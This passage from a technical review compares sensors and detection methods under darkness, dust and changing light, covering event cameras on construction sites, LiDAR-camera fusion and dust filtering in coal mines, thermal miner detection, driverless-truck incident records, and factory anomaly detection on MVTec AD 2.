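The event camera's advantage was larger for fast-moving objects. Among medium-sized objects in low light that moved more than 20 pixels per frame, EvRT-DETR found 60% using the event camera, compared with 19% found using the ordinary camera. Among nearly static ones, the figures were 66% and 43%. The camera was in a car, and even a parked van produces events when the camera drives past it, so this result does not contradict the claim that still objects vanish.

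### Rendered construction sites

PEOD has no construction sites, so Feng and Zhou rendered three in the 3D program Blender: a tunnel exit, a sandy yard and a yard full of steel reinforcement. A simulated vehicle carrying both cameras drives through each site for ten seconds. The detectors were not trained on these scenes.

In the sandy yard, cutting the floodlights to a tenth of their power reduced the ordinary camera's AP from 11.1 to 0.3, and that of EvRT-DETR, which used the event camera, from 6.8 to 4.9. Under the dimmed lights, the ordinary camera detected 0.5% of the labelled vehicles and the event camera 47.5%. In the tunnel, the ordinary camera scored higher over the whole run, 13.7 against 5.5 by day, although it briefly detected no vehicles when the sunlit exit filled its view. In the reinforcement yard, it scored zero even by day because its detector mistook the steel cages for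 one huge object.

These scores are too low for a safety system, and they cover only cars and dump trucks, not people or other heavy machines. The renderings contain no people, and Feng and Zhou left the excavator and wheel loader unlabelled because PEOD has no class for either. EvRT-DETR also raised false alarms on cages, scaffolding and parked machines. The renderings are useful for comparing bright and dim versions of one scene, but the size of the drop in scores depends on the simulated camera, which could amplify its signal at most 40 times. A camera with a larger lens opening would have failed only in dimmer light.

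### The worker who stands still

Neither experiment tests a fixed camera watching a motionless worker, such as someone welding or directing traffic. PEOD's labels may leave out such workers in poor light, because the annotators drew those boxes on grey images that software had reconstructed from events, and a person who produced almost no events would hardly appear in them. Without a box, the scoring would not penalise the event detector for missing the person, and it would count a detection from the ordinary camera as a false alarm.

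Memory can help a detector keep track of objects that stop producing events, but only for a while. *The Role of Recurrent Memory in Event-Based Vision* (Xiang, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recordings from a car. For objects that produced few events for their size, AP was 21.5 without memory and about 52 with the best kinds of memory. In one example, a car produced no events for two seconds, and simpler kinds of memory lost it while more elaborate ones kept it. But a welder may hold still for minutes, and a detector has no memory of a worker who was already standing still when the system started. In Feng and Zhou's test, erasing EvRT-DETR's memory at every frame cost only 1.1 points on dark sequences, so either few objects stopped producing events or its memory was poor at retaining them.

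Feng and Zhou recommend using event cameras alongside ordinary ones for night shifts, dusk, basements and tunnels, and for places where machines pass close by at speed. Cameras on moving machines are good candidates too. The ordinary camera remains useful because it still records a worker who stops moving, whom an event camera can miss. Feng and Zhou also advise avoiding flickering mains-powered lamps and using the sensor's own noise and flicker filters, because a flickering lamp can trigger events all over the picture.

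Their warning about scaffolding and steel mesh applies mainly to moving cameras. A mesh produces a great many events when the camera drives past it, but almost none when the camera is fixed and the light is steady. They want recordings from real sites before anyone relies on the technology, with an ordinary camera and an event camera mounted together and the same route filmed at morning, noon, dusk and night. They suggest filming workers who are moving, with static cones for reference. The recordings should also include workers who stand still for several minutes in front of a fixed camera.

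### Brightening the picture instead

A cheaper response to darkness is to keep the ordinary camera and brighten its images with software, but brightening alone does little for a detector. *AMIEOD* (2026) compares methods on ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs. A YOLOv3 detector scored 76.5% mAP without brightening, and four separate brightening programs changed this by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. Systems that train the correction together with the detector did better. IA-YOLO, which uses adjustable filters, gained 1.3 points, and AMIEOD, which chooses among several corrections for each image, gained 5.6. With the newer YOLOv7, AMIEOD gained only 0.5 points.

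For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drove a car along the same test-ground routes by day and by night and matched 9,538 day and night image pairs to within centimetres. Five of six brightening methods made an off-the-shelf detector worse at finding cars at night. The sixth, which was trained on the day and night pairs, raised AP from 31.6% to 36.3%. With a detector adapted to daytime images of the test ground, it raised AP from 16.6% to 55.0%. *DarkDriving*, like ConstScene, split its images at random, so the gain at a new place would probably be smaller. A fixed site camera could easily collect such pairs, at least until the site changes.

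A camera loses some faint detail when it converts the sensor's readings into an ordinary image with fewer brightness levels. In *Dark-ISP*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a detector the raw readings instead. On real low-light photographs, the detector scored 59.1% mAP with ordinary images, 67.3% with raw readings and standard processing, and 70.4% with raw readings and processing trained to improve detection.

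Feng and Zhou didn't use raw data from their ordinary camera, and doing so might reduce the event camera's lead in the dark. It would help less with a fast-moving truck, because a long exposure blurs the truck in the raw data too.

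## Dust and darkness in mines: combining cameras, LiDAR and thermal imaging

Event cameras and ordinary cameras both need light from the scene, and a coal mine tunnel may have very little. LiDAR supplies its own light, so a vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR can still measure its surroundings in the dark. Sensor fusion, which combines the data or detections of several sensors, helps most when the sensors fail at different times. Darkness affects only the camera, but dust affects both sensors.

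*Mine-DW-Fusion* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for driverless vehicles that carry workers, equipment and materials through underground coal mines. Most areas where these vehicles run have about 5 lux of light, roughly a hundredth of the level in an office. The air can hold up to 500 milligrams of dust per cubic metre.

### How Mine-DW-Fusion weights its sensors

Feng and Zhou's late fusion merged the finished boxes of two detectors. Mine-DW-Fusion combines the sensors earlier, before it has detected anything. It converts the camera image and the LiDAR points into two maps of the same area, both seen from above. Each cell of a map holds a list of numbers, called features, that describe what the sensor registered there. BevFusion, the system that Yan and colleagues started from, simply joins the two lists. Mine-DW-Fusion first estimates how much to trust each sensor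 in each cell:

1. It adds the average of the cell's features to their spread, compares the sum with its typical value, and converts the result into a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. It expresses each confidence as a mixture of "low", "medium" and "high", using thresholds that it learns in training. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a camera confidence of 0.3 would be two-thirds low and one-third medium, and a LiDAR confidence of 0.7 would be two-thirds high and one-third medium.
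3. It multiplies these shares to judge which sensor has the advantage. In this example, the combinations that favour the LiDAR add up to 8/9, and "both medium" gets the remaining 1/9.
4. Small networks turn these figures into one weight for the LiDAR and one for the camera, which add up to 1.

Where a sensor's weight is low, a further module fills in its features with information from the other sensor. For the LiDAR, the rule is

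F′ = F + C·(1 − W),

where F stands for the LiDAR's own features, C for the contribution from the camera and W for the LiDAR's weight. At a weight of 0.9, the module adds a tenth of the camera's contribution, and at 0.2 it adds four-fifths.

The confidence in step 1 measures how strong and varied the features are, not whether they are correct, so it could be high for a dense dust cloud that produces strong LiDAR features in front of the vehicle. Comparing the features with a typical value also hides damage that affects the whole view. If the typical value comes from the same map, as the formula suggests, dust that halved every feature would also halve the typical value and leave the confidence unchanged. The later module estimates each sensor's reliability separately, which may catch some of these cases.

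### Scores in dust, low light and uneven light

The team recorded 3,298 pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans in six areas of coal mines, using 2,632 for training and 666 for testing. The labels cover miners, mine cars, device boxes, materials and notice boards. The table gives mAP in percent. PointPillars uses only LiDAR, and LSS uses only the camera.

| Model | Sensors | All test scenes | Dust or fog | Low light | Uneven light |
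|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 56.0 | 43.1 | 48.5 | 56.8 |
| LSS | Camera | 47.9 | 24.8 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| BevFusion | Both | 60.5 | 49.2 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Mine-DW-Fusion | Both | 65.6 | 51.1 | 79.0 | 65.3 |

Mine-DW-Fusion did best in every condition, and its lead was largest in low light. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the system giving the camera less weight in the dark, where LiDAR still works. The system should work this way, but the other models' scores don't fit the explanation well. The camera-only model scored almost the same in low light as overall, and the LiDAR-only model scored 8 points lower in low light than in uneven light, although lighting doesn't affect LiDAR. Each condition has its own scenes, so the low-light scenes probably differed in other ways, such as the distance or type of the objects. Recording the same tunnel with the lamps on and off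 would isolate the effect of darkness.

Dust lowered every model's score. The camera-only model scored 23 points below its overall result, and the LiDAR-only model scored 13 below. Using both sensors still helped, since Mine-DW-Fusion scored 8 points higher in dust than the LiDAR-only model, but it beat BevFusion by only 1.9 points. That lead could be chance, because dusty or foggy scenes make up 12.7% of the collection, which would be about 85 of the test scenes.

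The overall lead of 5.1 points is also uncertain. Yan and colleagues tested the second module with one, two, three and four levels of detail, which scored 63.8, 63.4, 58.3 and 65.6. They chose the best version on the same test scenes they used to compare it with other models. The three-level version scored below BevFusion. A version with the new weighting but without the second module also scored below BevFusion, at 57.8, so adjusting the weights to the conditions does not explain the improvement by itself.

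The finished system processes 9.5 scenes per second on an A100, a data-centre processor. The mine vehicles travel at up to 2.5 metres per second, or about 26 cm per scene, which is acceptable if a vehicle's onboard computer can match that processing rate. Yan and colleagues have not yet addressed complete sensor failure, and their data come mainly from mines in southwestern China.

### What dust does to LiDAR

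If a LiDAR pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Dust can reflect part of the pulse back early. If that echo arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the LiDAR reports an object 3 metres away.

Dust also weakens the true echo because the light crosses the cloud twice. In the earlier dust cloud example, about 5% of the light from a worker reached a camera 30 metres away, according to the scattering formula. A laser pulse over the same distance would keep 5% of its light on the way out and 5% of that on the way back, or about 0.25%. LiDAR can still do better than the camera because it only has to detect a brief echo, while the camera has to separate the worker from a bright haze.

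In their review of surface mining, Anti and colleagues write that dust affects LiDAR ranging once transmittance, the share of light that gets through, drops below roughly 71 to 74%. The figure comes from an experiment with one commercial sensor by Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*. They describe it as the point where dust starts to affect measurements and add that it is "quite variable with conditions", a warning the review omits. The sensor could still measure distance well below that point, at a transmittance of 6% for a poorly reflecting target and down to 2% for a retroreflective one, which sends light straight back to its source like the strips on a safety vest.

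If these figures refer to light travelling one way, the dust in the example would start to disturb the LiDAR after 3 to 3.4 metres. The sensor could still detect a worker in dark clothing at 28 metres and one with reflective strips at 39 metres. From about 3 metres out to those distances, it can receive false echoes from the dust as well as true ones from the worker, so software has to tell them apart.

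Phillips and colleagues also found that when a LiDAR measures dust, it detects the front edge of the cloud instead of producing random noise. A dense plume can therefore look like a solid surface. According to *On the road with RST* in Australia's Mining Monthly, driverless trucks sometimes mistake dust for an obstacle and stop, which disrupts the mine's schedule. Hughes (2022) also lists dust among the challenges for Rio Tinto's LiDAR scanners, which look for obstructions where roads cross its railway. A loaded train there weighs about 37,000 tonnes and needs more than 700 metres to stop.

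### When two sensors fail together

If a camera and a LiDAR each miss a worker 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss the worker 1% of the time. Dust breaks that assumption. Suppose that the air is dusty 10% of the time, and that each sensor misses 5% of workers in clear air and 55% in dust. Each sensor still misses 10% overall, but even if the misses are independent within each condition, both sensors miss

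0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of workers, more than three times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. Some 93% of these joint misses happen in dust. A mine that tests its sensors separately, or mostly in clean air, would overestimate how much safety the second sensor adds.

Adding a sensor that works in dust would help more than adding another that fails in it. Radar is a candidate, as it was in the Tesla investigation. Mining Technology describes a test of two laser scanners and a prototype radar, in which the radar was the sensor suited to dense dust, mist and rain. Its measurements were less accurate than the lasers' but good enough to detect large objects. These would include haul trucks but may not include people.

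A system could also check the sensors' readings against each other. If the LiDAR shows a wall 3 metres ahead and the radar detects nothing there, the wall is probably dust. Rahman, Jewel and Madria (2026), in *Future Mining*, list the lack of such checks among the weaknesses of earlier mine systems, along with failure when smoke or dust is too thick to see through. Mine-DW-Fusion compares the confidence of its two sensors' readings, but that doesn't establish which is right when they disagree.

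### Filtering dust without deleting people

Dust filters are designed to remove false points from LiDAR scans. Older filters rely on dust giving faint, scattered echoes. One of the best, LIDROR, deletes a faint point if it has too few neighbours. It searches a wider area around more distant points, because even solid objects produce sparse points when they are far away. It may still delete points from a distant worker in dark clothing, since these are also faint and sparse.

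In *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications*, Cavieres, Cruz and Ruiz-del-Solar (2025) instead trained a neural network to judge whether each point is dust. The network uses the point's position, the strength of the reflected light, and the distance and direction to the nearest point in the previous scan. Comparing scans helps because dust drifts irregularly while walls stay still. When the LiDAR is on a moving vehicle, the program first corrects for the vehicle's motion, since otherwise the walls would appear to move too.

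The team collected 14,117 scans in five settings. In four, the LiDAR stood still indoors or in a courtyard while people spread dust. In the fifth, a robot carried it across a dry, windy field with a quarry, and an air blower raised the dust. The table shows each filter's precision and recall in the robot setting, counting a deleted point as a true positive if it was dust.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
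|---|---|---|
| LIDROR | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| New network, best version | 0.70 | 0.97 |

All three filters removed nearly all the dust, but they differed in how many real surface points they also removed. Of the points LIDROR deleted, 82% belonged to real surfaces, compared with 30% for the best new version. The average accuracies that Cavieres and colleagues report imply that LIDROR deleted about a fifth of all real points, and the new filter only 1–2%.

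That is a large improvement, but Cavieres and colleagues scored individual points, not people or vehicles, so it doesn't show how often the filter would erase a person. At 30 metres, the LiDAR's points are 18 cm apart horizontally, so only about three in each row land on a worker 60 cm wide. The filter's errors are likely to cluster, because neighbouring points on a dark jacket look alike, so it would probably remove all of a worker's points more often than random deletion, which would hardly ever do so. A walking worker also moves about 14 cm between scans, and the filter could mistake this for dust because movement is one of its cues. The direction of movement may help, since a person's points move together.

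The training method also biases the filter towards deleting points. Because dust points are rare, the team weighted errors on them more heavily, in inverse proportion to their share of the data, which is a common way to stop a network from ignoring a rare class. Dust makes up 8.1% of the points in the robot recordings, so missing a dust point counts about 11 times as much as deleting a real one. Near people, deleting real points is the worse error, because a leftover dust point may stop a truck, but deleting the points that show a worker may lead to the worker's death. A mine could change the weights, or slow the truck when the filter removes many points from its path.

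Results also varied between places. In one of the indoor settings, the new network's seven versions had precisions of 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the earlier network. But versions trained only on the four stationary settings did nearly as well on the robot as those trained on the robot's own data, with a best precision of 0.64, which suggests the network learned something about dust in general. It takes about 0.07 seconds per scan, fast enough for the LiDAR's ten scans per second. Cavieres and colleagues are applying it to underground loaders and rock-breaking hammers, but have not yet published results from those machines.

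### Thermal cameras and miners in smoke

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so it needs no lamp or laser. Addy, Gurumadaiah and colleagues collected thermal images for robots that search for miners after an accident (*A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario*, 2025). They mounted the camera on a four-legged robot in an experimental mine in Missouri and filmed volunteers working near a heat source of varying strength, working with tools at normal temperatures, and resting. The dataset has 7,049 images, 4,584 for training and 2,465 for validation, with labels for standing, bending, sitting, squatting and lying.

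The large versions of four detectors scored between 57% and 61% mAP without training on these images, and between 76% and 85% after training on them. In a more detailed comparison, the best model, YOLO11-l, scored 80.2%. It found 72% of the labelled miners, and 78% of its detections were correct. The smallest version of YOLO11 scored 80.1% with about a tenth of the parameters, which would save power on a robot. In the ConstScene tests, by contrast, larger models did much better. Addy and colleagues attribute the similar scores of their large and small models to the simple task and the small number of training images. Their figures for the RT-DETR-X detector are hard to reconcile, at 84.8% in the first comparison and 75.0% in the second.

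The model's 72% recall partly reflects mistakes about posture. If the model detects a bending miner but labels them as standing, the scoring counts an error. This was the most common mistake, probably because 44% of the labels are of standing people. For a rescuer, it matters much less than missing someone, which also happened with some bending and sitting miners. The published scores do not separate the two kinds of error, but the share of people the model found in any posture is probably higher than 72%.

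The effect of smoke is unknown because the team used fog machines to imitate it in some images but gave no separate score for them. They did not test dust. Thermal cameras typically record wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, and particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter little radiation. Fine smoke should therefore block less of a thermal image than of an ordinary one. Mine dust contains many coarser particles, so thermal cameras may have less of an advantage in dust. A fire also heats the rock, and a miner is hard to see in a thermal image against a wall at the same temperature as their clothes and skin.

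In a coal mine, any of these sensors must also be safe in explosive gas. In *Automated Object Detection and Change Quantification in Underground Mines*, Tejada Peralta, Bakzadeh and colleagues (2026) used a panoramic camera and a LiDAR that were not certified for explosive atmospheres. They note that a working mine would need certified devices or protective enclosures. An enclosure puts another window in front of the sensor, and dust can settle on it.

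### What the accident records show

The experiments show that dust can blind a mine vehicle's sensors, but not how often this has contributed to an accident. The most detailed public analysis, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), examined 998 haul truck safety incidents at a Western Australian mine between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while the mine was changing to driverless trucks. Trucks with drivers were involved in 566 incidents and driverless trucks in 432. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

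Pascoe and colleagues report 968 incidents per million hours for trucks with drivers and 866 for driverless trucks. Neither rate is very reliable, because the average they give for the whole site, 921, is higher than the site's rate in any single year. Road conditions were the most common hazard for driverless trucks, with 116 incidents, mainly because the trucks could not recognise a wet surface. Another 47 incidents involved a rock or a bank of earth that the truck had detected, and 38 involved a loss of communications. The trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle, so some braked suddenly and slid out of their lane.

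None of the incident categories for driverless trucks covers dust, dirty sensors or impaired sensing. Dust does appear in the account of the trucks with drivers, where it hid the trucks' trays from excavator operators and the crusher from truck drivers. It may still have affected the driverless trucks. The mine's database had no incident types, so Pascoe and colleagues assigned them from short written descriptions. If a truck braked for a dust cloud, the incident could have been counted among the 14 in which a truck detected an object and stopped suddenly.

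Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the state regulator's public summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents with automated equipment, 53 of them with haul trucks. The summary of a 2016 collision describes the truck's "vision" as impaired, but the cause was the angle at which it approached a water cart. When automated drill rigs hit other vehicles, the summaries typically don't explain why obstacle detection failed. In 2018, for example, a rig drove into a parked vehicle, and the mine halted its other automated machines to test their hazard detection. A dirty or dust-blinded sensor could have caused some of these collisions.

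The regulator's fuller reports point to other causes. In 2014, a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart at about 40 km/h, causing minor injuries to the cart's driver. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision to poor planning of the truck's route, the cart driver's unfamiliarity with it, and the truck's inability to stop in time after detecting the cart. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two trucks that moved off after a communications failure, as workers were about to board them. The trucks did not detect the people, but the report does not connect this with dust or dirt.

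Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for detailed reports of incidents with automated mining equipment and found them only in Australia. They found no such incidents in 91,957 US records from 2010 to 2020. The evidence is too limited to show whether degraded sensing has caused accidents with driverless mine vehicles, let alone to give a rate.

Some failures may never reach a safety regulator. Pascoe and colleagues found that the mine had filed many incidents with driverless trucks as financial rather than safety matters, and a stop caused by dust may be filed the same way because it mainly reduces production. If a truck fails to detect a vehicle in a dust cloud and narrowly misses it, no driver is on board to report the near miss. The trucks' recordings could help identify these events. In one case from January 2018, replays from a driverless truck showed that a light vehicle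 had passed within 10 metres of it, which the vehicle's driver had not reported. Mines could search the same recordings for objects that disappeared from view when dust arrived.

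## Factory inspection when the lighting changes: MVTec AD 2

A factory has more control over its air and light than a mine does. It can enclose an inspection camera, fix the lamps in place and present every part at the same angle, but conditions still drift. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that lamps age and that stray light can make one side of the picture brighter than the other. They warn that an inspection model may then reject good parts.

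Many such models use anomaly detection because a factory can rarely list, let alone photograph, every possible defect before production starts, but it soon has plenty of pictures of good parts.

### How PatchCore finds a defect

PatchCore, a widely used method from 2022, compares each new part with a store of features from good ones:

1. A network that has already learned from a large collection of general photographs processes pictures of good parts. It describes each small patch of a picture with a list of numbers, its features, and patches that look alike get similar lists.
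2. PatchCore puts these lists into a memory bank. Even a modest set of pictures produces a large bank. In an experiment with the same kind of matching in *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), 521 images of good engine blades gave 133,376 patches with 384 numbers each. PatchCore therefore keeps a varied selection and drops near-duplicates.
3. For each patch of a new part, it finds the most similar patch in the bank. The distance between the two is the patch's anomaly score:

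s(p) = min ‖f(p) − m‖, over all m in the memory bank.

Here f(p) stands for the new patch's features and m for a stored list. The scores form a map of the part, and the factory sets a threshold above which a patch counts as defective. Whether the part passes depends on the highest scores on the map.

The method gives a high score to anything unlike the stored patches, so it can flag kinds of defects nobody has seen before. This also makes it sensitive to changes in lighting.

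### Why a weak lamp can look like a scratch

Suppose each patch had only two features, brightness and edge strength, and every good patch in the bank had the values (100, 10). A scratch sharpens the edges and gives (100, 25), which is 15 away from the good patches, so a threshold of 12 would catch it.

If the lamp loses a fifth of its output, both numbers fall by a fifth, and a good patch becomes (80, 8). Its distance from the stored patch is √(20² + 2²) = 20.1. This is a higher score than the scratch got in normal light, so the factory rejects every good part.

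Raising the threshold doesn't help much. In the dim light the scratch becomes (80, 20) and scores 22.4, only 2.3 above a good patch, compared with 15 before. Ordinary differences between good parts could easily exceed that gap. Features from a modern network also react to brightness, though less strongly than these two numbers.

A change in lighting therefore has two separate effects, false alarms and missed defects. *ShiftSplit-AD* isolates the false alarms by altering only the images of good parts. In another test, it alters the images of both good and defective parts, as a failing lamp would.

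### Eight products under changing light

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem with real lamps, using more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. On the older MVTec AD collection, the best methods were often less than one percentage point apart, too close to tell which was better. The new collection is harder because metal reflects the lamps, vials and jelly let light through, and rice grains and walnuts overlap at random. Some defects are also tiny, such as bits of plastic that fill less than 0.1% of a picture of rice.

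The training pictures show only good parts. MVTec, the machine-vision company behind the collection, also provides a public test set with every defect outlined. It withholds the outlines for two private test sets, so researchers have to send their results to its server for scoring. One private set has the same regular lighting as the training pictures. The other shows the same scenes with lighting chosen at random from four to six settings for each product, such as underexposure, overexposure or an extra lamp.

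Both sets show the same scenes, so a lower score on the mixed set reflects the lighting rather than parts that are harder to inspect. The gap in scores probably understates the effect of unfamiliar lighting, because the randomly chosen settings in the mixed set include the regular one. If all settings are equally likely, between a sixth and a quarter of the mixed images have regular lighting.

### What the older methods lost

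In 2025 the leading methods scored below 60% average AU-PRO, which measures how well a model covers the defect regions. How poor that result is depends on the false-positive limit used. A limit of 0.30 includes thresholds at which a model wrongly marks up to 30% of the good pixels, too many for practical inspection. At the stricter limit of 0.05, *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) cites scores of 41.9% for PatchCore and 40.0% for EfficientAD, both in regular light. The 60% figure therefore probably refers to the 0.30 limit.

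In mixed light, PatchCore dropped to 35.8% and EfficientAD to 25.3%. The two scored almost the same in regular light, but EfficientAD's score fell more than twice as far as PatchCore's. A factory that compared them only in regular light would miss this difference.

Heckler-Kram and colleagues give the two results for seven older methods with another metric, the segmentation F1 score. It combines precision and recall over pixels:

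F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If a model marks 200 pixels as defective, 100 of them correctly, and the defects cover 400 pixels, its precision is 50%, its recall 25% and its F1 33%.

| Method | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 12.8 | 58.7% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% | 2.5 | 13.0% |
| RD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 1.4 | 7.7% |
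| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 9.0 | 50.9% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 7.4 | 48.1% |
| DSR | 10.9% | 9.5% | 1.4 | 12.8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0.3 | 8.1% |

MSFlow scored highest of the seven methods in regular light but fell behind three of the others in mixed light. It also failed almost completely on some products, which can't be seen from its average. On rice, its score fell from 19.1% to 1.8%.

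*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSFlow's AU-PRO at the 0.05 limit fell by 51.1%, but doesn't give the two scores. This is almost certainly a relative drop. No method reached 60% to begin with, so a loss of 51.1 points would have left MSFlow with less than 9%. The relative drop in its F1 score is also similar.

PatchCore's F1 is only 3.7% although its AU-PRO is 41.9%, probably because of the threshold. AU-PRO covers a range of thresholds, whereas F1 depends on a single one, which the developer has to choose without seeing any defects. When defects are small, marking even a small share of the good pixels lowers F1 sharply. If a defect fills 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, and the model finds all of it but also marks 1% of the good pixels, its precision is 9% and its F1 is 17%. PatchCore's F1 was already so low that its small relative drop is little evidence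 of robustness.

### SuperAD and the 2025 challenge

Scores on MVTec AD 2 rose quickly once a competition, the VAND 3.0 Challenge, used the dataset in spring 2025. Teams had about six weeks and could submit results only twice a week, which made it harder to tune a method to the private sets by trial and error. The organisers ranked the methods by F1 in both kinds of light.

| Method | Challenge | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Relative drop |
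|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISVL | 2025 | 53.81% | 51.43% | 4.4% |
| RoBiS | 2025 | 51.00% | 46.52% | 8.8% |
| ASEG | 2025 | 50.43% | 44.49% | 11.8% |
| SuperAD | 2025 | 47.75% | 43.19% | 9.6% |
| Filter-Former | 2025 | 44.43% | 39.68% | 10.7% |
| SuperADD | 2026 | 57.42% | 54.35% | 5.3% |

SuperAD, which came fourth in 2025, is essentially PatchCore with a better network. It uses DINOv2, which has about 300 million parameters and learned from images without labels. For each product, SuperAD picks 16 training pictures that differ as much as possible and stores their features from four depths of the network. Shallower layers respond more to edges and texture, while deeper ones respond more to the object as a whole. SuperAD compares a new part with these stored features at each depth and averages the four resulting anomaly maps. The network needs no further training, so a factory could add a new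 product by photographing good examples of it.

At the 0.05 limit, SuperAD's AU-PRO was 60.5% in regular light and 58.4% in mixed light, compared with 41.9% and 35.8% for PatchCore. Most of the improvement seems to come from SuperAD's better network, since the two methods' matching is so similar.

The F1 scores are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues set SuperAD's thresholds using labelled defects from the public test set, which a factory starting a new line would not have. They also report that F1 for sorting whole parts rose from 70.2% to 74.4% when the light changed. In the public test set, however, 120 of the 184 regular-light pictures show a defect, so a system that rejected every part would score an F1 of 79%. If the private sets have a similar mix, the rise may simply mean that SuperAD rejected more of both good and defective parts, rather than that it is robust to the change in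 light.

### SuperADD in 2026

In 2025 some teams had used a different model for each product. The 2026 competition, VAND 4.0, required one design with the same settings for all eight. For this competition, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, reworked SuperAD in several ways:

- They replaced DINOv2 with a version of its successor, DINOv3, that has about 840 million parameters.
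- They cut each picture into overlapping squares and process them separately, so that the network pays less attention to where in the picture a walnut happens to lie.
- They build the memory bank from seven-eighths of the training pictures instead of 16, and keep the most unusual patches.
- They multiply the pixel values of the training pictures by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate changes in exposure.
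- They set the threshold without any defects. The remaining eighth of the training pictures gives a range of scores for good parts. The team takes the value that 95% of these scores stay below and multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.5.

The random factor addresses the weak lamp directly. In the example with two numbers, suppose the bank also contained the dimmed good patch (80, 8). A good part in dim light would then have a distance of 0 and the dim scratch a distance of 12, so the threshold of 12 would nearly work again. But a uniform factor can't reproduce a shadow or a lamp that shines from another side. Roming and colleagues also apply the factor after centring the pixel values on an average, so a factor of 0.8 pulls dark and bright pixels towards a middle grey. This lowers the contrast without darkening the picture as a weak lamp would.

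SuperADD scored 57.42% in regular light and 54.35% in mixed light, ahead of the 2025 winner on both. Roming and colleagues put the drop at about 2 points, though their figures give 3.07. Cans and wall plugs account for nearly four-fifths of the drop. F1 on cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, so the system found almost no defects on them in mixed light. Scores for rice, sheet metal, jelly and vials changed by less than a point. The defects on the cans are hard even for people to see. SuperADD also tends to overlook missing material, as in an empty vial.

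It is unclear how much the altered brightness contributed, because the results combine its effect with those of the larger network and the other changes. ISVL lost a slightly smaller share of its score than SuperADD did.

It is also unclear whether the 2025 methods are fast enough for factory use. None of the teams stated how long their method takes, and the organisers doubted whether such large networks are practical on a production line. A line that makes ten parts a second leaves a tenth of a second to inspect each one. The VAND 4.0 Challenge (2026) added a prize for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance.

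### Which lighting does the damage

Four of the five ranked entries in 2025 built on another method, INP-Former, which has no memory bank. It summarises each test picture in a few lists of numbers, called prototypes, which describe what most of that picture looks like. It then tries to rebuild every patch from the prototypes and gives a high anomaly score to patches it rebuilds badly. This should help when a whole picture dims evenly, because the prototypes come from the same dim picture, but a shadow across half the picture is harder to handle.

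Liang and Osorio Rivera, at the University of Ljubljana, trained INP-Former on MVTec AD 2 and scored each lighting condition separately. They used a single model for all eight products and compared the default six prototypes with one. The table shows the change from regular light in percentage points, with AU-PRO at the 0.05 limit. The dataset identifies its other lighting changes by number, and the same number can refer to different lamps for different products.

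| Lighting | Image AUROC, one prototype | Image AUROC, six | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.73 | +1.11 | −0.28 | +0.49 |
| Underexposed | −2.61 | −4.04 | −3.05 | −4.70 |
| Shift 1 | −5.07 | −1.72 | −4.28 | −9.26 |
| Shift 2 (seven products) | −0.24 | −0.15 | +0.46 | −3.40 |
| Shift 3 (seven products) | −6.72 | −2.53 | −1.43 | −5.90 |

Overexposure changed the average scores little, while underexposure lowered all of them. But few products matched these averages. In underexposed pictures, the six-prototype model's AU-PRO fell from 66.0% to 46.5% for vials and from 35.8% to 19.4% for fruit jelly, the two transparent products, but changed by less than a point for the other six. Overexposure raised the jelly's score to 46.2%, perhaps because more light came through it. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) also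 found that lighting can reveal or hide a defect.

Walnuts show the opposite pattern. Underexposure barely affected them, but under shift 1 the six-prototype model's AU-PRO dropped from 64.0% to 22.3%, more than half of the total loss in that row. A walnut packer and a vial maker would therefore need to prepare for different lighting changes, and an average over eight products would not show this difference.

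The samples are small, with 15 defective and 4 to 12 good pictures of each product per lighting condition, and Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each version once. INP-Former also did poorly before the lighting changed. The default version's image AUROC was 63.4% on the whole public test set, compared with 99.7% on the older MVTec AD.

### How two metrics rank the same models in opposite order

Which model looks more robust to shift 1 depends on the metric. The six-prototype model lost less image AUROC than the one-prototype model (1.72 points versus 5.07) but more AU-PRO (9.26 points versus 4.28).

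For image AUROC, Liang and Osorio Rivera scored each picture by averaging its highest-scoring 1% of pixels, regardless of where those pixels were. AU-PRO, by contrast, depends on whether the high scores lie on the defect.

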